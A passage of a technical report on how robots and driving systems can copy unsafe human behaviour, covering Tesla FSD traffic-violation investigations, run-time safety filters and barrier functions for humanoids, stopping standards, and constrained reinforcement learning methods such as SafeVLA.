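Keeping only the clips with full stops would leave 5,000 from a million approaches. That might be enough clips, but drivers probably stop fully more often when another car is crossing, so a network trained on them might learn to stop for the crossing car and still roll through when the road is empty. The developer would need to include plenty of full stops at empty junctions.

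Rolling stops also show that the two faults can be hard to tell apart. The law treats a rolling stop as a bad habit whoever does it. A driver who slows to walking pace and looks both ways relies on human sight and judgement, but FSD has eight cameras that cover every direction at once, so in principle it might do this better than the driver. Another argument for copying drivers is that a car that stops dead where everyone else rolls may surprise the driver behind. Teslarati, citing Isaacson, reported in 2023 that a federal study was under way on whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human behaviour that blurs traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

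In an earlier and better-known case, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 because FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected no moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Tesla's engineers had programmed this as a feature, and the company disabled it with a software update. The engineers may have had human drivers in mind, but the recall is not evidence that a neural network learned the habit from data.

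### Keeping up with speeding traffic

In *Article 39*, an undated web page making the case for European approval of FSD, Tesla says the network at the core of the system learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla also asks regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases so that it can drive at an appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic.

The supporting study took 708 random samples from Europe in which FSD was over the speed limit. In 98% of what it calls high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. This shows that FSD fits in with other traffic, but not that its speed was safe. If most drivers speed past a school, a car driving at the median speed is speeding too. A car at 60 km/h has 44% more kinetic energy than at 50 km/h. Tesla does not attribute the speeding to human examples and may have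 designed it in, as it did with the rolling stops.

Tesla also reports that cars using FSD in North America had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather or time of day and cannot establish cause. A person was supervising the system, so the figures reflect the combined performance of the system and its supervisor. In a June 2026 letter that cites a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics". Even if the figures are right, a system with a low overall collision rate can still have copied a habit that is dangerous in a few places, such as outside schools.

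A petition of 23 September 2026 alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) began reviewing the petition on 9 October and has not yet decided whether to grant it. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and four reported incidents, none of them a crash.

### The US investigation into traffic violations

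On 7 October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened a much larger investigation, covering about 2.88 million cars, into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged. The regulator started with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The table shows the main types of violation. Crash reports are those that a federal order requires manufacturers to file, and some complaints describe more than one type.

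| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or to stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news article, takes this as a sign that the software made a wrong decision rather than missing the light. But a car would also stop and then drive on if its software matched another lane's green light to its own lane. NHTSA also found that several incidents had occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem. This cluster suggests that something about the junction caused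 the errors. A habit learned from drivers in general would be more likely to appear at many junctions, although drivers in one area could share a habit.

NHTSA (2025) had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports when it wrote to Tesla for information on 3 December 2025. It asked what caused the violations and whether an attentive driver could have intervened. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the system perceived and planned. Those records could show whether the system misread a light or made a bad decision. The letter does not mention the possibility that the system learned the behaviour from human drivers.

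Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA later gave the company until 17 April to finish the crash timelines, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). On 2 September 2026, Sina reported that the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and that NHTSA had not ordered a recall. The agency could close the case, seek a recall or move to an engineering analysis. It has already moved to an engineering analysis in a separate investigation of how FSD responds to poor visibility.

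It is unclear whether one fatal crash at a stop sign resulted from a habit copied from human drivers. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 failed to stop at a sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, on 6 July 2025 and hit a car that was turning left, killing its 82-year-old driver, Stephen Field. Tesla's report to the regulator confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but the published details do not specify whether it was FSD or the simpler Autopilot, and they give no cause. The crash was still under investigation when Lambert wrote. Drivers who roll through stop signs usually slow down and look for other cars first, so the system could just as well have failed to detect the sign or the other car.

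An investigator would need access to Tesla's training data to trace any of these violations to imitation. They would first find clips of similar junctions and count how often the human drivers committed the same violation. Tesla could then retrain the network without those clips and test whether the behaviour became less common.

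## Filters that stop or correct a movement at run time

A safety filter checks a proposed movement just before the robot makes it, and changes or rejects the movement if it breaks a rule. Developers can use one without tracing a hazard to its source, because a filter that slows a fast hand near a face works the same way whether the movement came from a carer's reach, a fight clip or a retargeting error. But a filter can only act on the information it receives, and the simplest filters receive no information about people.

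### Fixed limits

The most basic filter caps joint angles, joint speeds and torques. It needs no camera and almost no computing time, which makes it hard to break. But the same cap applies in an empty room and in a crowd. Under the collision model described earlier, a leg with an effective mass of 3 kg could hit an adult's abdomen at up to 1.3 m/s. To keep a foot 65 cm from the hip within that limit, the cap would have to hold the hip to 2 radians per second at all times. This would probably impair ordinary walking, so developers tend to set the cap near the motor's maximum.

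*SafeFlow* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks before limits like these, so every command has to pass three gates. The system controls a G1 through text commands. A generator turns each command into a reference motion, eight frames at a time, and a tracking policy follows it.

The first gate checks the wording. A language encoder turns the command into a vector $e$, and the gate measures how unusual that vector is:

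$$d^2 = (e-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the command vectors used in training, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. The team set the threshold so that 95% of the training commands pass.

The second gate checks the generator, which makes a movement by starting from random noise $z$ and following a learned velocity field $v$. The gate nudges $z$ by a tiny distance $\delta$ in 16 random directions $\epsilon_m$ and measures how strongly the field responds along each one:

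$$g_m = \epsilon_m^\top\,\frac{v(z+\delta\epsilon_m)-v(z)}{\delta}$$

The generator is stable if the 16 responses are similar. If their standard deviation exceeds 5, the gate rejects the movement, because slightly different noise could have produced quite a different movement.

The third gate rejects any movement that exceeds the G1's limits on joint angle, speed or acceleration. After a rejection at any gate, the system replaces the command with "stand" and moves the robot smoothly into a standing pose.

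The first gate worked well on test commands:

| Commands | Example | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "walk forward" | 2,275 of 2,362 |
| Actions absent from training | "levitate" | 9 of 100 |
| Extreme acrobatics | "flying tornado kick" | 23 of 100 |

A stricter threshold blocked 95% of the absent actions and 93% of the acrobatics, but also 9.4% of the ordinary commands. The second gate's score is less reliable. Given one movement that ends in a fall and one that doesn't, the score ranks the one that ends in a fall as riskier 61.7% of the time with the team's own tracking policy, compared with 50% for guessing. With larger tracking policies, the figure reached 89.9%. The three gates together add about 4 milliseconds.

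In simulation, the robot finished 98.6% of its sequences without falling, compared with 80.6% for an earlier system called TextOp. The difference is mostly due to the generator, which Cho and colleagues had steered away from joint-limit violations, self-collisions and jerky motion. On the physical G1, the gates blocked a "double backflip" and the robot stood still until the next command.

The same robot carried out "punch" and "boxing". Both movements are familiar, stable and within the motors' limits, and none of the gates checks whether a person is in the way. When SafeFlow blocks a tornado kick, it is because the kick is unusual or likely to fail. The gates mainly protect the robot, though they also give some protection to people it might otherwise fall on.

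### Slowing down near people

To protect people, mobile robots in warehouses commonly use a sensor to measure the distance to the nearest person, and slow or stop if that person comes too close. The distance that triggers this response has to cover how far the person and the robot together move while the robot reacts and brakes.

Suppose a robot's hand moves at 2 m/s, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the hand can brake at 20 m/s². The hand travels 20 cm before braking and another 10 cm during the 0.1 seconds it takes to stop. A person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 32 cm in those 0.2 seconds. The robot therefore has to start reacting when the person is 62 cm from the hand, plus an allowance for measurement errors.

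A biped may also fall over, so Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, a vendor's document, adds a term to the separation distance for the area that a falling humanoid would sweep. For a robot 1.3 m tall, this raises the distance in the example from 62 cm to about 1.9 m. The term makes physical sense, but a robot that stops whenever someone is within 1.9 m can't do close-range tasks such as handing them a cup.

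Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) quotes a broader version of this objection from Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of Agility. Wise said that warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, while the core value of a humanoid is to "go out and touch things". Wise wanted what the industry calls cooperative safety, in which people and robots share a space but don't handle the same object at the same time, and said that no humanoid had it.

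Agility says its Digit 5 humanoid can work safely alongside people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. It also signals with lights or sounds before it moves. The article adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable, and riskier to be near, than similar machines on wheels. Even if the design works as intended, this approach suits a warehouse aisle better than a bedside, where the robot has to touch the person.

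### Control barrier functions

A fixed stopping distance is crude because it allows full speed at 63 cm and none at 61 cm. A control barrier function tightens the speed limit gradually. It is a function $h$ that is non-negative in safe states, and the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall.

For a hand approaching a person, let $d$ be the distance between them and $d_0$ the smallest distance allowed. Then

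$$h = d - d_0, \qquad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the hand may use up the remaining gap. If the person stands still and the hand approaches at speed $v$, the distance shrinks at that speed, so $\dot h = -v$. Substituting this into the rule gives

$$v \le \alpha(d-d_0)$$

With $d$ = 0.5 m, $d_0$ = 0.2 m and $\alpha$ = 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 0.6 m/s. The limit falls to 0.2 m/s at $d$ = 0.3 m and to zero at $d$ = 0.2 m. A hand that always moves at the limit halves the gap between $d$ and $d_0$ about every 0.35 seconds, so it never reaches $d_0$.

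The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. If the policy outputs a velocity of 1 m/s toward the person and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the speed toward the person to 0.6 m/s and keeps the sideways speed, so the hand can still move around the person.

If the person also approaches at speed $u$, the rule becomes $v \le \alpha(d-d_0)-u$. When a child leans in at 1 m/s from half a metre away, the right-hand side is −0.4 m/s, so the hand has to back away at 0.4 m/s or faster.

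The rule can also allow contact. Setting $d_0$ to −9 cm permits a speed of 0.18 m/s at the moment of touching, which is the speed that the ISO force limits imply for a 3 kg robot part touching a face. This partly answers Wise, although the robot then needs a compliant controller to limit the force during contact.

### A punch that cannot stop in time

The derivation assumes that the hand can instantly reach any speed the filter sets, but a real arm needs distance to brake. Stopping from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, so a 4 m/s punch slowed at 20 m/s² needs 0.4 m. If the fist starts braking 0.5 m from the person and has to stay 0.2 m away, it has only 0.3 m to stop in and will overshoot the limit by 0.1 m.

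If the filter started braking instantly, the fist would stop 10 cm from the person, inside the forbidden zone but without touching them. If the filter takes 50 milliseconds to react, the fist travels 20 cm before braking starts and hits the person at 2 m/s. For an effective mass of 3 kg hitting the face, the collision model gives a force of about 730 newtons, eleven times the limit.

A better barrier includes the braking distance:

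$$h = d - d_0 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

For the punch this equals −0.1 m, so the state is already unsafe and the filter should have acted sooner. Had the fist started from rest 90 cm from the person and accelerated at 20 m/s², it would have had to start braking within 0.19 seconds, just before it reached full speed. A camera and person detector that together take 0.1 seconds would use up about half of that time. A filter for copied strikes therefore has to check the planned movement before the swing develops, because measuring the fist's speed halfway through leaves too little time to brake.

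Choosing a larger $\alpha$ doesn't solve the problem, because following the simple speed limit exactly requires a deceleration of $\alpha v$. With $\alpha$ = 2 and a speed of 0.6 m/s, that is a gentle 1.2 m/s². With $\alpha$ = 10, the limit would allow 3 m/s at the same distance but require braking at 30 m/s², which this arm can't do.

### A barrier around every part of the body

A robot can hit someone with an elbow while its hand is well clear. Yang, Li and Ames (2026), in *PAC-MAN*, gave each part of a G1 its own barrier and tested the idea on dodgeball. For part $i$,

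$$h_i = \lVert p_{ball}-p_i\rVert - (\rho_{ball}+\rho_i)$$

where $p$ is a position and $\rho$ a radius with a small margin. The rule is again that $h_i$ may fall no faster than $\alpha h_i$.

Their strongest version uses a similar barrier, based on squared distance, for the part in most danger. It turns the rule into a limit on the robot's joint velocities, $\eta^\top v \le b$. Here $\eta$ describes how each joint's motion brings that part closer to the ball, and $b$ is the most closing motion the barrier allows. The filter replaces the velocities the policy wants, $v_{des}$, with

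$$v^* = v_{des} - \frac{\max(0,\ \eta^\top v_{des}-b)}{\lVert\eta\rVert^2}\,\eta$$

If the desired movement stays within the limit, the fraction is zero and the movement is unchanged. Otherwise the formula removes only the excess and spreads the correction over the joints that contribute to it.

The table gives the percentage of simulated throws that the robot avoided without falling, when it had to walk back to its place after each throw. The balls came from 2 to 3 metres away and took about 0.6 seconds to arrive. A robot that stood still avoided only 4% of them. Developers can also use a barrier as a training signal and then remove it, as the middle columns show.

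| What the policy knows about the ball | No barrier | Barrier for each part, in training only | Joint barrier, in training only | Joint barrier kept as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 96 | 93 | 95 | 98 |
| View from a fixed head camera | 86 | 89 | 76 | 90 |
| View from a camera that follows the ball | 92 | 94 | 90 | 95 |

The run-time filter gives the best result in every row, but it always receives the ball's exact position and velocity, even when the policy has only a camera. A real robot doesn't have that information. Yang, Li and Ames therefore left the filter out of their physical test and used the policy trained with a barrier for each part, which dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand.

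These barriers protect the robot from a ball. To protect people from the robot, a developer would replace the ball in the formula with a person's head, trunk and limbs, and the robot would have to locate all of them as they move. The robot learned its style of evasion from 1 minute 43 seconds of human crouches, leans, sidesteps and leaps. Because it had no barrier for bystanders, it could have leapt into someone while dodging the ball.

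### Filtering by what a movement means

A filter that uses only distance can't distinguish a punch from a handshake, and forbidding both makes the robot much less useful. Contextual safety filtering, which Yang, Hou and colleagues present in *CSF* (October 2026), is meant to block a movement only when its target makes it harmful. Unlike the unlearning methods described earlier, it doesn't remove kicks from the model, so the robot can still kick a ball.

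A developer writes rules in ordinary language, each naming a forbidden behaviour and whom it protects, such as violently striking a child. For each rule, the text-to-motion generator itself produces an example of the forbidden behaviour, $x_{unsafe}$. It also produces a safe reference motion, $x_{safe}$, from a harmless version of the user's command. If the library of harmless commands has nothing suitable, the safe reference is simply standing.

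The generator builds a movement in steps, and at each step it has an estimate $\hat x$ of the finished result. The filter measures how far that estimate has gone from the safe reference toward the unsafe one:

$$m(\hat x) = -\frac{\langle \hat x - x_{safe},\ x_{unsafe}-x_{safe}\rangle}{\lVert x_{unsafe}-x_{safe}\rVert}$$

This is the margin. It is zero at the safe reference and negative on the side of the unsafe one, so it can serve as a barrier function. The filter then solves a quadratic program, which means finding the point with the smallest squared distance from a target while obeying linear rules:

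$$\min_x\ \tfrac12\big\lVert x-\big((1-\gamma)\hat x+\gamma x_{safe}\big)\big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i(x)\ge(1-\rho)\,m_i(\hat x)$$

The number $\rho$ sets how much of the violation to remove in one step, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to pull toward the safe reference beyond what the rules require. Each active rule has one constraint.

Real movements have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. The safe reference is at (0, 0), the unsafe one at (4, 3) and the estimate at (3, 1). The margin is −(3×4 + 1×3)/5, or −3. With $\rho$ = 1 and $\gamma$ = 0, the filter moves the estimate three units back along the unsafe direction, to (0.6, −0.8), where the margin is zero. This keeps the part of the estimate perpendicular to the direction of the forbidden strike. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the result is (0.3, −0.4), which is closer to the safe reference and preserves less of the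 original movement.

A scene gate controls which rules are active. The user's command can activate the rules if its wording is closer to a forbidden behaviour than to a harmless one. The robot's camera can also activate a rule by detecting the kind of thing that rule protects. For example, if a person is in view, the rule about striking people becomes active even when the command sounds harmless, such as "Punch the wall".

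The scene can change after the robot starts moving, so a second component, the runtime shield, checks the part of the reference motion that the robot hasn't yet carried out. If a section breaks an active rule, the shield waits briefly, then blends from the robot's current pose into a safe movement.

### Testing the filter on four generators

Yang, Hou and colleagues tested six rules, four about violence toward people, one about children and one about animals. They wrote 28 pairs of harmful and harmless commands and ran each command three times in every combination of scene (with or without someone to protect) and filter (on or off). This produced 672 clips for each of four generators, or 2,688 in all.

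The gate activated the right rules in every harmful case. However, the researchers told the system who was in each scene, so the test covered only the choice of rules, not whether a camera would have spotted the person.

The filter cut the rate of dangerous events by 90% on three generators and by 80% on the fourth, ECHO. The measure counts sustained bursts in which a hand or foot is both extended and moving fast, using a threshold that 95% of unfiltered harmless movement stays below. It is a reasonable sign of a punch or kick, and it is separate from the margin, so the filter isn't judged by its own criterion. But it doesn't measure contact, force or distance to a person, so it could miss a slow shove down a flight of stairs and would count a fast swing through empty air.

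The filter preserved between 88% and 100% of harmless clips, depending on the generator. A clip counted as preserved if the filter changed it no more than the generator's normal variation, or if the change brought it closer to the safe reference, so a clip could change a good deal and still pass. A separate scale measured how much the filter altered harmless movement, from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (the robot just stands still). Scores ranged from 0.21 with the generator Kimodo to 0.64 with MotionHiFlow. MotionHiFlow works with compressed movements in which strikes and harmless actions lie close together, so the filter has to apply a stronger correction.

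This drawback matters most in a home, where a person is often in view, so the rules would be active much of the time. As with unlearning, the rules could impair ordinary reaches as well as punches.

In the physical trials, a G1 used a generator called ARDY and the SONIC tracking policy. It didn't punch when told to punch a person, and when told to punch a pillar, it did so only when nobody was present. In another trial, a person came into view after the robot had begun to strike an object, and the robot stopped the strike and moved into a safe pose. The team also tested kicks. These trials show that the complete system can work on a real robot, but the paper doesn't report a success rate, how close the person was, or how quickly the robot reacted. The distance and reaction time would show whether the shield could have stopped the 4 m/s punch in the earlier example.

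The filter on the G1 also does not correct the robot's travel through the room. The researchers chose this deliberately, because otherwise the filter could satisfy a rule by sliding the whole body away from the person while the arm went on punching. As a result, a robot told to walk up to someone and kick them may drop the kick but keep walking. In the collision model, a 35 kg robot that walks into an adult's abdomen at 1 m/s produces a peak force of about 430 newtons if its whole mass counts, nearly twice the limit for brief contact. Yang, Hou and colleagues list correcting the robot's travel as future work. Until then, a distance barrier on the robot's body could fill this gap.

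### People the robot doesn't detect

A filter that depends on detecting people doesn't protect anyone it fails to detect. The camera in the dodgeball study covered 102 degrees horizontally, while a spin kick sweeps through most of a full circle. The camera was also tilted upward to follow balls. If it was 1.2 m above the floor, it would have missed everything below about 1.05 m at a distance of one metre, including a small child standing there, directly in front of the robot.

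How a filter responds to missing information matters as much as the camera it uses. When the dodgeball system lost track of the ball, it gave the policy an image in which everything was far away. That was sensible for a game, because a robot that leaps at every flicker in the image can't play well. A filter meant to protect people should instead slow the robot when tracking fails, even though this will cause many unnecessary stops.

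### Wrong models and missing rules

Barriers also depend on an accurate model of the robot. In the retargeting tests described earlier, body parts were on average 10 cm from their intended positions in the room, even in simulation. If the filter uses planned rather than measured positions, an error of that size takes up half of a 20 cm safety margin. SafeFlow and CSF both check the reference motion, but the tracking policy can depart from it to keep the robot upright, so a robot that stumbles may throw out an arm in a movement that neither filter has checked.

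CSF blocks only movements that someone has thought to forbid. Its six test rules all concern violence, so none of them clearly covers the dancing robot whose outstretched arms hit a boy in Shaanxi. A developer who read about that accident would probably add a rule about turning with arms extended near people. Distance barriers need no list of forbidden movements, because they apply to any fast approach, whatever the movement means. A household robot would need both methods, because they catch different hazards.

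Some movements also bypass the filter. SafeFlow's gates and CSF's main filter work on a text-to-motion generator, so they wouldn't have checked the kick that a G1 robot copied from its operator in December 2025. A filter can cover every source only if the developer puts it after recordings, generated motions and teleoperation commands merge.

### Stopping a robot that needs power to stand

Every filter needs a safe fallback for when it rejects a movement. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, cutting the power usually works. This is a category 0 stop, which COVR's European test protocol *Test Mobile Robot Arm for Dynamic Stability* defines as the immediate removal of power from the motors. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to a controlled halt before losing power.

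A walking biped falls over if it loses power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so it can create a greater danger than the one that prompted it, according to *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor's article in Machine Design. MIT Technology Review reports that the IEEE group that studied humanoid standards considers tipping over the main safety problem.

A rough calculation supports bringing a walking robot to a controlled stop rather than cutting its power. Suppose a robot 1.3 m tall is walking at 1 m/s and slows evenly to a halt over two steps of 0.4 seconds each. It travels 40 cm and stays standing. If it loses power instead, it could topple across more than a metre of floor, with no control over where it lands.

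Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's Digit robot that had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if communication failed. They later moved a dedicated safety computer on board and gave it a category 1 stop, so that Digit could halt under control when it lost contact or its main software made a bad decision. Agility still judged this insufficient to protect people and kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

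A controlled stop still requires something to balance the robot while it slows down. If the balance software or its sensors have failed, as the developers suggested after the kicks in Shaoxing, the robot may be unable to stop safely with or without power. Stopping in the middle of a kick is even harder, because the robot first needs a clear spot to put down its raised foot.

### ISO 25785-1

Existing standards offer little guidance on stopping a biped. According to Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, the rules that are hard to apply to humanoids include those on emergency stops, worst-case stopping distances and the "safe condition" after a power loss. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO pointed out that its industrial robot standards don't cover the risks of a robot moving around, that its standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that its service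 robot standard doesn't apply to industry.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was at the committee draft stage in June 2026, and committee members were being consulted on the text. A public draft and final approval normally come later. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026, and Fraunhofer IPA expects publication in 2028.

The published scope of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", so the standard can't treat a loss of power as automatically safe. The scope doesn't specify which kind of stop a robot must use, how far it may travel while stopping, or whether it should sit, kneel or stand afterwards. How much the standard helps someone standing next to a humanoid will depend on those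 details.

It will help only some of them, because it is limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls. It would not have covered the dance in Shaanxi or the kicks at the amusement park in Xinjiang and the museum in Xiangyang.

China may regulate those settings sooner. Xinhua reported that on 2 December 2026 the country's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety. Comments are open from 3 to 9 December. The plans are at an earlier stage than the ISO draft, but the finished standards would be binding on manufacturers, whereas ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

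## Rewards and constraints added to imitation training

Developers can try to change the policy so that it outputs dangerous movements less often, instead of relying on a run-time filter to catch them every time. They usually train the policy to imitate first, then improve it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that includes a penalty for doing harm. Imitation comes first because a policy trained from scratch by trial and error rarely learns to balance on one leg and swing the other.

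### The combined objective

The second stage looks for the policy that maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\big(r_{task} + \lambda\,r_{imit} - w\,c\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_{task}$ rewards the robot for doing its job and $r_{imit}$ for resembling the human example. The cost $c$ measures harm, for instance how many newtons a contact force is over its limit. The weights $\lambda$ and $w$ set how much imitation and harm matter, $\gamma$ makes later steps count slightly less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training episodes. Adding terms like $-wc$ to a reward is a form of reward shaping.

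*Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 paper from the driverless taxi company Waymo, showed that adding rewards to imitation can work with human data. Waymo researchers trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded urban driving. The policy learned to imitate the human drivers and also earned reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the hardest simulated scenarios, it failed over 38% less often than a policy trained by imitation alone. The simulation included other road users from the recordings, so the policy could be penalized for hitting them.

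Developers of vision-language-action models have since adopted a similar order. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes models that first clone robot demonstrations and then, in recent work, learn from preferences or rewards. According to the survey, trial and error on real robots is expensive and mistakes have physical consequences. These are good reasons to do this stage in a simulator, but the simulator then has to include whatever the robot might harm.

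### When a penalty slows a strike

Suppose a policy has learned a fast strike from a human clip. Slowing the strike enough to stay within the force limit reduces the imitation reward by 3 units per episode. At full speed, a blow that lands on a person exceeds the limit by 600 newtons and incurs a penalty of $600w$. If such a blow lands in 1% of training episodes, the average penalty is $6w$ per episode, so slowing down increases the total reward only if $6w > 3$, or $w > 0.5$.

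The weight required depends on how often the simulated robot hits somebody:

| Episodes in which the strike lands on a person | Average cost of the fast strike | Weight needed to slow it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $300w$ | above 0.01 |
| 1% | $6w$ | above 0.5 |
| 0.01% | $0.06w$ | above 50 |
| None | 0 | no weight is enough |

The usual tracking policies belong in the last row, because they train in a simulator without people. A developer could add a force penalty with a very large weight to one of them and still get the same kick.

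The calculation also assumes that the policy can't detect people, so it has to slow every strike or none. If it could recognise the 1% of episodes in which the blow would land, it could slow down only in those. It would lose 3 units to avoid a penalty of $600w$, so any weight above 0.005 would be enough. In this example, perception makes the penalty a hundred times more effective and lets the policy keep striking fast in an empty room.

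### A weight that adjusts itself

Choosing $w$ by hand is awkward, since nobody knows in advance how much imitation reward a slower strike will lose. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the developer choose a limit $d$ on the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_{task}+\lambda\,r_{imit})\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c\Big]\le d$$

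The training algorithm still subtracts $wc$ from the reward, but it updates the weight as it goes:

$$w \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ w+\eta(\bar c-d)\big)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost in the latest batch of episodes and $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the limit in the strike example is an average excess of 1 newton per episode and $\eta$ is 0.01. The fast strike has an average excess of 6 newtons, so the weight rises by 0.05 per update and reaches 0.5 after ten updates. The policy then slows down and the excess drops to zero, but the weight now falls by 0.01 per update, and soon the fast strike earns more reward than the slow one again. If training continues like this, about one strike in six will be fast. The average excess is then 1 newton, which satisfies the limit, but the fast strikes are as dangerous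 as before.

The constraint can also fail without warning. If blows land in only 0.1% of episodes, the force of the fast strike averages 0.6 newtons across all episodes, which is within the limit, so the weight stays at zero and the policy never changes.

### SafeVLA and its successors

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the constrained method to vision-language-action models. Its simulated robot finds and picks up objects in furnished homes. Violations include repeatedly bumping into things in a tight corner, hitting an obstacle that has left its view, damaging fragile items, tipping a knife off a table edge and touching a lit stove. Each violation counts as 1, and the limit was 20% of the total that ordinary fine-tuning had settled at.

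The table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode for each kind of training:

| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find it, then pick it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Imitation, then task reward | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| The same with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
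| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's total safety cost is 83.58% lower than that of training with a task reward alone, and it succeeds slightly more often. A robot that is better at its task has more chances to break things, and in the hardest task, training with the task reward alone tripled the safety cost of the imitated behaviour.

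In a separate comparison, no fixed weight that kept the cost within the limit achieved as high a success rate as the self-adjusting weight. But the method depended on the simulated homes used for training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in single rooms without the hazards, its cost in the first task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, slightly worse than the result of simply subtracting costs from the reward.

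These hazards affect the robot and household objects, and none involves hitting a person. The starting policy also hadn't learned from people. It imitated shortest paths computed in simulation. SafeVLA is therefore good evidence that constrained training can change an imitated behaviour, but it hasn't been shown to remove a hazard inherited from human data. The team also ran a trained policy on a two-armed physical robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up an object.

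In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object that a limit on average cost allows occasional serious violations, and that the weight on that cost can oscillate. Their method trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current state. If it can, the policy learns from the task reward alone. If the estimate is too low, the policy learns only to get back to safety. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores by answering questions about each camera image, such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

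Tayal and Nambi report an average cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's across five simulated environments. Their results table shows a smaller reduction, 55% in total cost or 47% if each environment counts equally. The success rate rose by 13 percentage points. They acknowledge that the method needs plenty of experience close to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare. A robot striking a passer-by is one such rare event.

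Another successor, *SafeDojo* (2026), trains with safety costs that a video model predicts for the robot's possible actions, so some of the mistakes happen only in generated video. *VLSA* (2025) rejects this approach as insufficient because safety learned through rewards remains one objective among several, and argues for explicit limits while the robot is running.

### Filtering actions during training

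A collision penalty teaches the policy nothing until there is a collision. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, provide earlier feedback by running a control barrier function inside the simulator. If the filter has to change the proposed velocity $v_{policy}$ to a safe one, $v_{safe}$, the policy loses reward:

$$r_{cbf} = \min(\dot h+\alpha h,\,0) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_{policy}-v_{safe}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

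The first term measures how badly the proposal breaks the barrier rule, and the rest grows with the size of the correction.

In the earlier barrier example, a hand may approach at up to 0.6 m/s and the policy proposes 1 m/s. The first term is −0.4, and the rest of the sum is −0.47 when $\sigma$ = 0.5, the setting in the paper's navigation test. That test multiplies the sum by 100, so the proposal receives a penalty of 87, compared with a penalty of 1 for hitting an obstacle and a reward of 20 for a step straight toward the goal at full speed. The policy therefore learns mainly from unsafe proposals that the filter has already blocked.

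In the navigation test, a simulated point moves around obstacles on a flat plane. These are the success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

| Safety measure in training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

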